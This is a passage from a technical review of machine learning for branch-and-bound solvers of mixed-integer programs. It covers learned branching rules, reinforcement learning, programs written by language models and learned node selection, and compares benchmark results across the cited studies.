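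Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the network generalised better than the rule it copied or was just quicker. On this evidence it was just quicker, since its trees were about eight times as large as strong branching's. The network's worse choices of variable may explain only part of that gap. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) attributes strong branching's small trees mainly to side effects of solving its trial linear programs rather than to its choice of variable.

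On hard set covering problems, which were four times as large as any it had trained on, the network reduced the average time by 11% compared with SCIP's default and solved five more runs. Results on the other problem families were mixed.

| Family and size | SCIP's default: time | SCIP's default: nodes | Network: time | Network: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions, medium | 17 | 689 | 10 | 657 |
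| Auctions, hard | 136 | 5,511 | 114 | 5,169 |
| Facility location, medium | 156 | 142 | 121 | 339 |
| Facility location, hard | 632 | 110 | 563 | 338 |
| Independent set, medium | 111 | 729 | 193 | 1,841 |
| Independent set, hard | 2,046 | 2,675 | 2,024 | 2,997 |

On facility location problems, branching with the network produced trees two to three times as large as those from the default rule, but the solver still finished sooner because each branching decision took much less time.

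The network did worse than the default on medium independent-set problems, solving 82 of 100 runs while the default solved them all. Yet the network was the fastest of all the methods on 42 runs, one more than the default. It seems to have done well on many of these problems and very badly on the rest, and its tree size on a single problem varied by 88% on average from one seed to another. On the hard problems, the network and the default had nearly the same average time, but the default solved 42 runs and the network 29.

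Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that 20 test problems per size were very few compared with 10,000 for training. Gasse and colleagues also saw performance drop on still larger problems in early experiments, although a network trained on medium problems did well on them. Bayramoğlu and colleagues later pointed out that the network ran on a graphics processor.

### When the copy leaves the expert's path

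In branch-and-bound, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, a wrong answer changes the examples that follow, because each split creates the subproblems on which the solver must decide next. Suppose the network misses a decisive variable near the root and splits on an irrelevant one. Both children still contain the decisive variable, along with a restriction that strong branching would never have imposed. The training data may contain nothing like these subproblems, so the network is more likely to choose badly again in each of them. Researchers call this distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it meets in use.

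A network that agrees with strong branching 65.5% of the time would make five matching choices in a row only 12% of the time, if agreement at one node were independent of agreement at the next. Many of the mismatches will be harmless near-ties, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure how many. Cheng and Basu construct problems on which departing from strong branching in just the first few levels makes the tree far larger.

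In *Lookback for Learning to Branch*, Gupta, Khalil and colleagues (2022) therefore stopped choosing among trained networks by their accuracy. They tested each network on 100 medium-sized problems and kept the one that solved the most, breaking near-ties by time and then by tree size. The most accurate networks did poorly by these measures. Selected this way, the plain 2019 design solved 65 of 100 large independent-set runs within 45 minutes, compared with 32 for SCIP's default. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the 2019 defeat on independent-set problems does not seem to reflect an inherent weakness of the graph network.

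Another remedy is to collect training examples away from the expert's path. In the usual procedure, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, the solver switches at random between strong branching and a faster rule while it gathers data. In *Parameterizing Branch-and-Bound Search Trees to Learn Branching Policies*, Zarpellon, Jo and colleagues (2020) also had the solver make the first 1, 5, 10 or 15 splits at random in some training runs before the expert took over, so that the data would include the expert's responses to a bad start.

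Random mistakes aren't necessarily the mistakes that a trained network makes. A method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects those directly:

1. Train a network on the expert's examples.
2. Let the network guide the solver and record the subproblems it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done at each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2.

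Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, measured how much DAgger contributes to Seq-BnB, a system that learns both branching and which node to open. They started from 10,000 expert examples and added about 10,000 in each of 11 rounds. A version trained on the same number of examples from expert runs alone needed 51% more nodes on set covering, 58% more on auctions, 36% more on independent set and more than twice as many on facility location. These figures cover both kinds of decision, so they don't isolate the effect on branching. The winners of the branching track in a 2021 competition also used DAgger, combining it with the 2019 network, according to Seyfi, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2023) in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Temporo-Attentional Graph Neural Networks*.

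Training data also contain few examples from the upper levels of the tree, where errors do the most harm. A full binary tree has one root and 512 nodes on its tenth level, so a random sample of nodes comes mostly from the lower levels. *Dynamic Stratified Contrastive Learning with Upstream Augmentation for MILP Branching* lists this scarcity among the main weaknesses of neural branching rules and proposes creating extra examples for the upper levels.

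### Adding the history of the search

In principle, the subproblem and the current incumbent determine which split is best for the subtree below, so the search history adds no further facts about the problem. But working out the best split from the subproblem takes a lot of computation, as strong branching shows, while the results of past splits help predict it with very little. This is why pseudocosts work, and why researchers expected a network without them to improve if it were given more information about the search.

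Gupta and colleagues found that the variable strong branching picks at a child node is often the one it ranked second at the parent, a pattern they call "lookback". This is plausible because, if two variables affect different parts of a problem, branching on the first should change little about the benefit of branching on the second. The 2019 network often failed to follow this pattern, so the researchers changed the training in two ways. The first is a variant of the loss that moves a small share of the target probability from the best candidate to the second-best. The second is an additional loss term, applied only where the pattern holds, that penalises the network if its outputs for the child differ from those it gave the same candidates at the parent.

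On large independent-set problems, these changes reduced tree size by 22% and time by about 15%, and the solver completed 70 runs instead of 65. On facility location, the trees became slightly larger, but the time still fell by about 10%. The history is used only during training. When solving, the network still takes only the current subproblem as input, so its decisions take no longer than before.

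Zarpellon and colleagues wanted a single branching rule for very different kinds of problems, so they dropped the constraint graph and gave the network information about the search instead. Their system, TreeGate, describes each candidate with 25 numbers, including its record in past splits, and the whole tree with 61 more, including its growth rate and the depths of the open nodes. TreeGate uses the tree's state to compute weights between 0 and 1 that scale the signals from the candidates' features, so a feature's importance can change as the search goes on.

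The TreeGate network was trained on 19 problems from standard collections, with SCIP's default rule as the expert, and tested on eight others. The search ran without primal heuristics and was given the optimal value at the start. TreeGate averaged 2,239 nodes on the test problems. The same network without the tree's state needed 3,069, and the 2019 graph network needed more than 33,000, even though it often ran out of time. SCIP's default rule needed 713, or 1,277 after correcting for nodes saved as a side effect of its trial linear programs. The graph network, trained on the same mixed collection, matched its expert's top choice only 15% of the time. Its earlier success had depended on training and test problems from the same family.

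TreeGate uses a summary of the tree that doesn't record the order of events. T-BranT (2022) adds past branching decisions, but as an unordered collection. Seyfi and colleagues instead feed each variable's embeddings from the last few steps into a recurrent network, which processes them in order. *Towards Better Branching Policies* (Zhang, Zhang and Fan, ICLR 2026) presents the most developed version of this idea, Mamba-Branching.

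Mamba-Branching starts from TreeGate's features and treats the search as one long sequence. For each step, the sequence contains the embeddings of all the candidate variables, followed by the embedding of the chosen one. Entries from the same step share a position number, which identifies the candidates that were alternatives to one another and preserves the order of decisions. With 50 candidates per step, 24 steps make about 1,200 entries. Mamba-Branching processes them with Mamba, a sequence model whose computation grows in proportion to the sequence's length. A transformer, the design behind most language models, needs computation that grows with the square of the length because it compares every entry with every other.

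Candidates at the same node tend to look alike. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues adjust the embeddings before the main training, moving the expert's choice closer to a summary of the whole candidate set and the other candidates away from that summary. The model then learns to imitate SCIP's default rule.

The results below are for collections of varied real problems and come from Papernotes' summary of *Towards Better Branching Policies*. The node counts include the correction for side effects. The last column shows the area between the incumbent's value and the bound over time, so a lower number means the solver closed the gap sooner.

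| Branching rule | Small problems: nodes | Small problems: seconds | Large, easier problems: seconds | Large, harder problems: gap over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-Branching | 2,092 | 112 | 124 | 12,320 |
| TreeGate | 2,180 | 114 | 145 | 14,626 |
| T-BranT | 2,715 | 166 | 210 | 13,538 |
| Pseudocosts | 7,308 | 209 | 183 | 17,097 |
| SCIP's default | 1,227 | 83 | 68 | 12,741 |

Mamba-Branching used 4% fewer nodes and 2% less time than TreeGate on small problems, and around 15% less of both on large ones. Using history doesn't always help, since T-BranT also uses it and did worse than TreeGate in three of the four columns. Zhang and colleagues report better computational efficiency than SCIP, but in these figures Mamba-Branching was faster only on the harder problems, by 3%. On the rest, SCIP's default rule, which the model imitates, was clearly faster.

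Tests with parts of the model removed suggest that the order of events matters. Without position numbers, the average tree grew from 2,272 nodes to 3,481. With a transformer that could hold only ten steps, it grew to 5,138. But skipping the preliminary adjustment of the embeddings also raised the average, to 3,001, so the gain over TreeGate may not come from history alone.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of search history more directly by removing it from Seq-BnB's branching decisions and changing nothing else. With the history, Seq-BnB processed about 10% fewer nodes on set covering and auctions, 14% fewer on independent set and 31% fewer on facility location, and it took less time on all four problems.

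Seq-BnB saves time less consistently when compared with the 2019 network combined with a standard rule for choosing nodes. On larger auction problems, Seq-BnB processed fewer nodes on average than the older network (5,134 versus 11,772) but took longer (791 seconds versus 619). The node counts may also overstate Seq-BnB's advantage, because Liu and colleagues include runs that hit the time limit, and a slower rule processes fewer nodes in the same time.

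## Learning from the solver's own cost: reinforcement learning and programs written by language models

Training a network to imitate strong branching brings its choices closer to those of strong branching, but may not shorten the search. The alternative is to run the solver with a candidate rule and adjust the rule based on tree size or running time. Researchers have done this with reinforcement learning since 2020. More recently, they have also had language models write branching rules as short programs, and kept the programs that gave the smallest trees or shortest runs.

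### Where strong branching is a poor teacher

A network that copies strong branching's choices misses the side benefits of strong branching's trial linear programs, and the choices themselves can be poor. Scavuzzo and colleagues point out that strong branching depends on the relaxation's value changing when the solver fixes a variable. On some problems it doesn't change, for instance because the relaxation has so many equally good solutions that ruling out a few leaves the value the same. Both drops are then zero for every candidate, so every score is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹² and the solver chooses by its tie-breaking order. A network trained on such nodes can learn little except that order.

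Strong branching looks only one split ahead, even when the scores are informative. *Learning in Spatial Branching* (González-Rodríguez, Gómez-Casares and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this limits performance on problems whose objective and constraints contain products of continuous variables, such as x₁x₂. The solver's linear relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, which may not equal the product. The solver reduces the mismatch by splitting a variable's range in two, so it must choose a variable at every node, much as a MILP solver does.

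The experiment simulated a perfect model, one that always made strong branching's choice, instead of training one. The simulated model's running time excludes the trial computations. The table compares it with three ways of using a pool of six hand-designed rules, on 240 problems with at most 20 variables and a ten-minute time limit.

| How the solver chose the variable | Problems solved | Time (seconds) | Nodes |
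|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, free copy of strong branching | 196 | 72 | 80 |
| Best rule for each problem, known in advance | 198 | 58 | 85 |
| Rule with the best immediate bound at each node | 199 | 62 | 84 |
| Rule picked for each problem by a trained model | 197 | 72 | 96 |

The perfect copy had the smallest trees by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme cases. A variant of it had the largest trees by the ordinary mean, with 845 nodes compared with 672 for the best rule per problem. It did well on most problems and very badly on a few.

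The second row isn't a fair target, because no real system knows the best rule in advance. A fairer one is the last row, which describes a working model that chooses once per problem. That model was as fast as a perfect copy of strong branching, which nobody could build. The result may not carry over to MILPs, whose relaxations behave differently, but it shows that even a perfect imitation of strong branching can leave a solver slower than it could be.

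### Branching as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a sequence of decisions in which each choice changes the situation for the next. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* sets out branching in this form:

- The state is the whole tree built so far, together with the incumbent.
- The action is the choice of a variable to split on at the current node.
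- The transition is what the solver does next. It creates the two children, solves their relaxations, prunes what it can and moves to another open node.
- The reward is −2 for every split, because each split adds two nodes. The episode ends when no open node remains.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the total reward still to come. In the budget problem from the first section, the solver made two splits, which gave a total reward of −4 and a tree of five nodes. In the example with ten triangles, the good order gives a total reward of −2 and the bad order −4,094. The policy with the highest total reward therefore produces the smallest tree.

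The bad order in the triangle example also shows why this is hard to learn. The solver receives the same reward of −2 after each of its 2,047 splits, so no single reward shows that splitting on the variable *a* would have ended the search at the root. Working out which decision caused a poor total reward is called credit assignment.

Parsonson, Laterre and Barrett (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Branch-and-Bound Optimisation using Retrospective Trajectories*, report that a poor branching rule can take tens of thousands of steps on set covering problems with 500 constraints and 1,000 variables, with hundreds or thousands of candidates at each step. The branching rule also doesn't control which node the solver visits next. The solver may jump to a distant part of the tree that the network has no information about, which makes the consequences of a split hard to predict. Because training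 begins with almost random choices, runs are longest early in training.

### Scoring a split by the subtree below it

Etheve, Alès and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Variable Selection in a Branch and Bound Algorithm*, shortened the path from a decision to its score. They judged each split by the number of nodes in the subtree below it. If V(s) is the size of the subtree that starts at node s, and s₀ and s₁ are the node's children, then

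V(s) = 1 + V(s₀) + V(s₁).

Once a run has finished, scoring each decision only requires counting the nodes in its subtree. In a full binary tree with 1,023 nodes, the average subtree has about nine nodes, so most scores depend on very few later decisions.

Making every subtree small doesn't always make the whole tree small. A good solution found in one subtree lets the solver prune another, so searching a larger subtree can shrink the whole tree if it produces a better incumbent sooner. Etheve and colleagues proved that these two goals don't conflict under depth-first search, in which the solver finishes one subtree before it starts the next. Subtrees affect one another only through the incumbent. Whichever variables the solver branches on, by the time it finishes a subtree it has either found the best solution there or proved that nothing there beats the incumbent, so the next subtree starts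 with the same incumbent value. This argument fails under breadth-first search because the solver works on many subtrees at once.

The network predicts the subtree size for every candidate variable and picks the one with the smallest prediction. During training, it occasionally picks at random to try out alternatives. Subtree sizes can differ by orders of magnitude, so the training divides each squared error by the size of the whole tree to keep a few huge trees from dominating.

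The test problems came from the French electricity company EDF. One involved a small local power grid and had 54 yes-or-no variables, and the other involved a chain of hydroelectric plants and had 96. After training on 200 examples of a problem, the network built smaller trees than full strong branching on both, and its trees were similar in size to or smaller than those of CPLEX's default rule. This is evidence that a rule learned without an expert can build smaller trees than strong branching, not just run faster. But the problems were easy, and CPLEX ran depth-first with its cuts and simplification routines switched off. On harder problems, the random trees at the start of training became too large to be practical.

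In 2022 Scavuzzo, Chen and co-authors developed the idea into the "tree MDP", in which an action leads to two next states instead of one. *TreeDQN* (2023) trains a network on the same model with a reward of −1 per step, so the value at the root is the negative of the tree's size. According to the later survey by Scavuzzo and colleagues, the 2022 method did worse than the graph network trained to imitate strong branching on problems where strong branching works very well, but found better strategies where strong branching performs poorly. This is what one would expect if imitation is limited by the quality of the expert.

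Depth-first search can keep the solver for a long time in a region that a better incumbent would have let it prune. Parsonson and colleagues therefore let the solver choose nodes in its usual way and reorganised the tree afterwards. Their method, retro branching, starts at the highest node not yet used, picks a closed leaf below it, and records the path between the two as a training example. It repeats this until every node the branching rule visited belongs to exactly one path. Each step on a path receives a reward of −1, except a split that closes its subtree, which receives 0. Each state on a path lies directly below the one before it, so no path can be longer than the tree is deep.

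Parsonson and colleagues had no proof that short paths lead to a small tree. They argued that strong branching and pseudocosts also work well despite ignoring the order in which the solver opens nodes. In their tests, retro branching did three to five times better than Etheve's method and came within about 20% of the graph network trained by imitation on problems with 500 constraints and 1,000 variables. On small problems, it could find better strategies than imitation.

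*SORREL* (2024), by Feng and Yang, combines the two approaches. It first learns from recorded runs of existing heuristics. Because it uses the outcomes of those runs as well as the decisions, the heuristics need not be good. It then continues with reinforcement learning on its own runs and imitates the best of them.

### Looking several splits ahead

A tree MDP isn't strictly an MDP, because each transition leads to two next states instead of one. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* shows that this makes no difference when training compares a prediction with the outcome one split later, but does when it uses an outcome several splits later. After k rounds, the tree MDP has expanded every branch and has 2^k open nodes. A depth-first solver makes one split at a time, so it has only k + 1 after k splits. Training on the tree MDP's 2^k nodes therefore means learning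 the sizes of trees the solver doesn't build.

The strict version avoids this by treating the whole tree as the state. Etheve's result still allows the network to look only at the current node and the incumbent, provided that the search is depth-first. Let Q(o, a) be minus the number of nodes that will be added below node o if the solver splits on a and chooses well from then on. The training target after k splits is

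Q(o, a) ← −2k + Σᵢ maxₐ′ Q(oᵢ, a′),

where the sum covers the k + 1 nodes still open below o. The first term counts the nodes already added, and the rest is the network's own estimate of what remains.

On set covering, looking three splits ahead instead of one reduced the average tree from 159 to 152 nodes. Most of the method's advantage over earlier ones came from a change unrelated to MDPs, which was to have the network predict a probability for each of many ranges of subtree size instead of a single number. With both changes, the method needed 27% fewer nodes and 38% less time than retro branching on problems of the training size. Contrary to Parsonson and colleagues, the study found that retro branching was no better overall than Etheve's method at that size, and that depth-first search was no great handicap in practice.

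### Planning with a learned model of the search

A standard MDP also allows planning methods from board games. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations of the current position and spends most of its simulations on the moves that look best so far. Simulating a move takes almost no computation in a board game, but in branch-and-bound it means solving two linear programs, so planning with real splits would be at least as slow as strong branching.

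Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Branch-and-Bound*, replaced the real splits with imagined ones. Their system, PlanB&B, follows MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of how positions change. It has three networks:

- The first turns the current node and the incumbent into an embedding.
- The second takes this embedding and a variable, and predicts the embeddings of the two children that a split would create.
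- The third takes any embedding, real or predicted, and estimates which variable is best, how large the subtree will be, and whether the solver will prune the node without splitting it.

A simulation starts from the current node and picks a variable. PlanB&B predicts the two children, drops any that the solver is predicted to prune, and continues from the deepest one left. After several splits, it adds the number of splits made to the predicted sizes of the subtrees still open. Comparing many of these totals gives a better choice than the third network's first choice, and the network is then trained to make that better choice directly. The simulations never solve a linear program, and errors in them can only lead to a poor split.

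Strang and colleagues tested PlanB&B in SCIP on set covering, auctions, independent set and the multiple knapsack problem, which packs items into several containers of limited capacity. In the main comparison, they turned off the simulations during solving, because planning adds to the solving time, and let the trained network choose alone. The table shows average times in seconds on problems larger than those used in training, excluding the time spent simplifying each problem beforehand. The strict MDP row comes from the team's earlier study, which used the same test problems.

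| Branching rule | Set covering | Auctions | Independent set | Multiple knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP's default | 48 | 15 | 90 | 22 |
| Full strong branching | 398 | 255 | 2,172 | 13 |
| Imitating graph network | 23 | 9.4 | 39 | 44 |
| Imitating graph network, depth-first | 23 | 10 | 52 | 131 |
| Etheve's method | 71 | 116 | 477 | 65 |
| Tree MDP (2022) | 221 | 31 | 44 | 123 |
| Retro branching | 59 | 18 | 1,863 | 80 |
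| Strict MDP | 46 | 12 | 81 | 109 |
| PlanB&B | 46 | 9.1 | 41 | 51 |

The three older reinforcement learning methods generalised badly, and each was slower than SCIP's default on at least three of the four problems. PlanB&B was faster than the default on three. Overall, it took about a quarter less time than the default but about 20% more than the imitating network, which it outperformed only on auctions, and only slightly. On knapsack problems, all of the networks took at least twice as long as the default, and full strong branching was the fastest method, so none of these networks is safe to use on every problem.

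On problems of the training size, PlanB&B beat the imitating network, which took 16% longer on average, and SCIP's default, which took 3.6 times as long. Strang and colleagues call this the first evidence that a branching rule trained by reward can outperform one trained to imitate strong branching. The lead over imitation may be smaller than it looks, because the two networks' confidence intervals overlap when the imitator uses SCIP's normal node order. These problems are also very easy. For set covering, SCIP takes 4.7 seconds to simplify the problem, and the search then takes 0.9 seconds with PlanB&B or 2.3 with the default, so PlanB&B cuts the total time by about a fifth.

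Depth-first search explains much of the difference between the two sizes. The order in which the solver explores nodes matters only until it finds an optimal solution. With the imitating network, the solver found one after 14% of the search on average on the smaller set covering problems, and after 25% on the larger ones. On knapsack problems it found one only at the very end, and forcing the same network to search depth-first caused the largest slowdown there, tripling the solving time.

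When Strang and colleagues switched the simulations back on for independent-set problems, 50 simulations per decision made PlanB&B's trees about 20% smaller than the imitating network's at the training size. On larger problems, planning cut PlanB&B's own trees by up to half, but its best solving time, reached with only nine simulations per decision, just matched the imitating network's. PlanB&B can therefore use extra computation to choose better splits, much as strong branching does, but for both methods it is hard to make the smaller trees save more time than the extra computation takes.

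PlanB&B chose the same variable as strong branching less often than the imitating network did, so closer copying doesn't explain its results. On the smaller independent-set problems, it matched strong branching's choice 39% of the time, compared with 45% for the imitating network. On the larger ones the figures were 39% and 40%, so the evidence for a different strategy comes mainly from the small problems.

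All these methods trained a separate network for each family of problems. Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2025), in *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization*, instead trained one network on 25 varied public problems. They gave it TreeGate's features and a reward that compares its progress with that of SCIP's default rule on the same problem. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy, so that one unlucky run doesn't ruin it.

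On 33 easier test problems, the network needed fewer nodes than TreeGate on 73% and fewer than T-BranT on 79%, but fewer than SCIP's default on only 18%. Node counts understate the default's work because they exclude the trial linear programs it solves. On 33 harder problems, the network closed the gap faster than the default on 47%. The solver was given the optimal value at the start and ran without primal heuristics, and the study does not include a full comparison of running times. For varied problems, reward training has improved on imitation but has not matched the hand-designed rule.

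### Programs written by a language model

Reinforcement learning tries to work out how much each decision contributed to a run's performance. *LLM4Branch* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this credit assignment by scoring a complete rule on complete runs. This is practical only if the rule is simple enough for a search to find a good one in a limited number of trials. The rule is a short Python function that receives 91 features of each candidate variable, may use at most ten of them, and returns a score.

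The search begins with a program that chooses at random and runs for 200 rounds:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives a description of the features, one earlier program with its measured cost, and several other earlier programs for inspiration. It writes a new program and marks the numbers that need tuning.
2. The solver tries the program on four training problems. If the program does more than 25% worse than SCIP's default rule on any of them, the system discards it.
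3. A numerical optimiser tunes the marked numbers in 50 steps. At each step it picks new values, runs the solver on the four problems and uses the resulting tree sizes to decide what to try next.
4. The solver runs the tuned program on eight problems, including the first four, and the system stores the program with its average number of nodes.

The best program for auctions shows how little such a rule contains. Let f be the variable's fractional part, d the number of constraints it appears in, and Ψ⁺ and Ψ⁻ its pseudocosts, all rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 at each node. With rounded coefficients, the score is

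4f(1 − f) + d + 0.26 (1 − |Ψ⁺ − Ψ⁻|) + 0.30 (Ψ⁺ + Ψ⁻).

A variable with f = 0.5, d = 0.2 and pseudocosts of 0.6 and 0.4 scores about 1.71, while one with f = 0.2, d = 0.5 and pseudocosts of 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 1.49. The language model had written two further terms, but the optimiser set their weights to zero. The ingredients are all familiar from hand-designed rules. Preferring fractions near one half is hardly better than random choice when used alone, but here it is one of the two most heavily weighted terms.

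Hou and colleagues tested the programs in SCIP on 80 new problems of each size and family, with a one-hour limit per run. These are the average times in seconds for the hardest size, counting an unfinished run as an hour.

| Branching rule | Set covering | Auctions | Facility location | Independent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP's default | 983 | 222 | 675 | 2,344 |
| LLM4Branch | 953 | 245 | 512 | 1,512 |
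| Simple network, same features | 1,539 | 470 | 534 | 2,964 |
| Hybrid network | 1,044 | 260 | 603 | 2,656 |
| Graph network on a CPU | 1,833 | 229 | 730 | 2,824 |
| Graph network on a GPU | 847 | 199 | 609 | 2,757 |
| SORREL on a GPU | 1,173 | 204 | 726 | 2,134 |

On set covering, the program led the default by only 3% and solved 61 problems, while the default solved 60. The graph network took almost twice as long as either on an ordinary processor (CPU) but was the fastest method on a graphics processor (GPU), so its ranking on set covering depends more on the hardware than on the quality of its choices. On auctions, the default beat the program by about 10%, so the claim by Hou and colleagues that the program outperforms every other CPU method doesn't hold there.

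The result is clearest on independent set, where the program solved 39 of the 80 problems, against 27 for the default and 15 for the graph network. The program uses a weighted sum of four terms and no pseudocosts. On the easy problems, it matched strong branching's choice only 25% of the time, about half as often as the graph network.

To isolate the effect of dropping the expert, Hou and colleagues repeated the whole search with the same form of rule, but selected programs by how often they agreed with strong branching. On easy independent-set problems, agreement rose from 25% to 39%, but the average time also rose, from 11 seconds to 45. On set covering, agreement rose from 50% to 54% and the average time from 3.2 seconds to 3.9. For rules this small, copying the expert is the wrong goal. Imitation might do less harm in a large network, which can reproduce more of the expert's behaviour.

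The system trained on eight problems per family, while the networks learned from 10,000. It still needed a lot of computation because it ran the solver on those few problems repeatedly. With four problems, 50 tuning steps and 200 rounds, tuning alone could take up to 40,000 runs. A complete search lasted six to ten hours and used about $0.20 worth of language model output, so nearly all the expense came from running the solver.

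Removing the numerical tuning raised the average time on easy independent-set problems from 11 seconds to 28, and removing the feature descriptions instead raised it to 17. Changing the language model that wrote the programs had less effect, as three others, including GPT-5, gave times between 9 and 10.5 seconds.

The programs are only partly specialised to the problem family they came from. Hou and colleagues tested each program on the other three families, and the programs beat SCIP's default in six of the twelve cases. On facility location, all three programs from other families did worse than the default. The facility location program took almost three times as long as the default on independent set.

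### Rewriting a solver and proposing cuts

A program that only scores variables can't damage the solver's guarantee. Language models can also change parts of the solver that the guarantee depends on, and the results then need a separate check.

SATLUTION, which researchers at NVIDIA presented in 2025, applies the same cycle of writing, testing and selection to whole SAT solvers. Language model agents edit the source code of solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, tens of thousands of lines in all, and SATLUTION selects versions by their measured performance. The resulting solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition. Selecting for speed alone would be dangerous, because any edit could introduce a bug that makes the solver call a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. SATLUTION therefore checks new versions' answers by substituting reported solutions into the formula and, when a solver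 reports that no solution exists, by having a separate program verify the solver's proof. An answer that passes these checks can be trusted even if the agents' code has bugs.

EvoCut, also from 2025, uses language models to propose and refine cutting planes for a family of MILPs, according to Hou and colleagues' review of related work. It tests each proposed cut on sample problems to check whether the cut removes a known optimal solution. This catches many mistakes but doesn't prove that a cut is valid.

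The budget problem shows how a cut can pass such a test and still be wrong. Projects A and B together cost 11, so with a budget of 10 the constraint A + B ≤ 1 removes no allowed selection. It would pass on every sample with that budget. If the budget rises to 11, the best choice is to fund both A and B, for a return of 24. A solver that still uses the cut will miss this choice and report 19 as the proven optimum. A bad branching rule wastes time, but a bad cut can produce a wrong answer without any sign of error. To keep the guarantee, someone must prove the cut valid for the whole family, or the solver must check it again on each new problem.

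## Choosing subproblems, early solutions and cutting planes

To finish a run, a solver has to find an optimal solution and prove that no other solution is better. A trained model can help with one of these tasks without helping with the other. Suppose the solver starts the budget problem from the first section with the best selection, A and C, which returns 19. The root's bound is still 21.8, so the solver must split on A and then on B, and the tree has the same five nodes as before. On other problems, good solutions are rare, and the solver can prune much of the tree as soon as it has one.

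Nair, Bartunov and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks*, measure the two tasks separately, using the value of the best known solution as the reference. The primal gap, the distance from the incumbent's value to the reference, measures progress in finding good solutions. The dual gap, the distance from the solver's proven bound to the reference, measures progress in proving optimality. The primal-dual gap, the distance from the incumbent's value to the bound, reflects both tasks, as does total solving time.

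Branching mainly affects the proof. Node selection and early solutions mainly affect finding, while cuts mainly tighten the bound.

### Learning which node to open

He et al. trained their node selection model to imitate an oracle, a rule with access to an optimal solution computed beforehand. The oracle always opens the node that still contains this solution. In the budget problem, it would open the root, then the child with A, then the grandchild with A but without B. The other two nodes are needed only to prove that the solution is optimal.

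The model scores each open node with a weighted sum of features such as its bound, its depth and the pseudocosts of the variable last split on. It is trained to score the node containing the optimum higher than every other open node. A second model can discard the chosen node without exploring it, so the solver can no longer guarantee an optimal solution. If this model wrongly discards 2% of the nodes on the path to the optimum, the search will lose the optimum after about 50 such nodes on average.

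The table shows the results on four collections of problems. The last column counts only comparisons between a node that contained the optimum and one that didn't.

| Collection | Speed-up, both models | Speed-up, discarding only | Average loss in solution value, both models | Wrong node comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIK (knapsack constraints) | 4.7× | 4.5× | 0.004% | 34% |
| Regions (auctions) | 2.3× | 2.5× | 0.7% | 32% |
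| Hybrid (auctions) | 1.2× | 1.0× | 0.0% | 44% |
| CORLAT (wildlife corridors) | 1.6× | 4.4× | 9.0% | 80% |

The speed-ups compare a search that skips the proof of optimality with a SCIP run that completes it, so they don't show that the models made exact solving faster. When SCIP was limited to the same time as the learned search, its solutions were worse on MIK (0.3% from the optimum) and slightly better on Regions. Most of the gain came from discarding nodes. The node selection model contributed little, which is unsurprising because it often ranked the wrong node first.

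Yilmaz and Yorke-Smith (2021), in *A Study of Learning Search Approximation in Mixed Integer Branch and Bound*, tested the same kind of model with and without a guarantee of optimality. Their network considers only the two children of the current node, and either picks one or marks both as promising. Its training labels come from the ten best solutions to each training problem. In the exact version, the solver later returns to the children it passed over. On set covering, the best exact version took 36 seconds on average and SCIP's default node selection rule took 26, although the difference was not statistically significant.

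The version that discards the other child was better at finding good solutions. Under equal time limits, its gap to the optimum was less than a sixth of the default's. But plain depth-first search, with no learning, also had a gap less than half of the default's. Yilmaz and Yorke-Smith explain the result by showing that their models largely imitated SCIP's own rule but never broke off a dive early. Much of the advantage may therefore come from diving deeper.

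### Comparing nodes as graphs

Fixed feature lists leave out most of a node's structure, as they do in branching. Labassi, Chételat and Lodi (2022), in *Learning to Compare Nodes in Branch and Bound with Graph Neural Networks*, instead represent each node as a graph of variables and constraints, together with its bound and an estimate of the best solution below it. One network gives each node a score g, and the probability that the second of two nodes is better is

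f = 1 / (1 + exp(g₂ − g₁)).

The solver prefers the node with the lower score. With scores of 2 and 1, the second node is better with probability 0.73. Swapping the nodes changes this probability to 0.27, so the solver prefers the same node in either order.

The labels again come from an oracle that favours the node containing the optimum. While collecting examples, the solver records the oracle's answer and then does the opposite. This exposes the network to situations like those its own mistakes will create, and takes less computation than DAgger's repeated rounds.

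Labassi and colleagues chose three problem families in which finding feasible solutions is the main difficulty: routing goods through a network with a fixed fee for each link used, satisfying as many logical clauses as possible, and a variant of independent set in which some edges can be removed for a penalty. The solver used the learned comparison only until it had found two feasible solutions, then returned to Benichou and colleagues' pseudocost estimate. These are average solving times in seconds, including the time to prove optimality.

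| Problems | SCIP's default | Pseudocost estimate alone | Graph network | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow, training size | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Network flow, larger | 26.7 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 19.9 |
| Satisfying clauses, training size | 9.3 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Satisfying clauses, larger | 12.9 | 12.1 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Independent set variant, training size | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
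| Independent set variant, larger | 19.1 | 24.9 | 22.8 | 22.6 |

The neural network clearly helped only on clause-satisfaction problems, where it took almost 30% less time than the default. On network flow problems, always opening the node with the best pseudocost estimate was at least as fast as using the neural network.

The last column gives a rough limit on what this kind of imitation can achieve. Even given the optimal solution in advance, the oracle cut the default's time by at most a third, and it was slower than the default on the largest problems. A network that copied the oracle perfectly would therefore save only a moderate amount of time, even on problems chosen because their solutions are hard to find.

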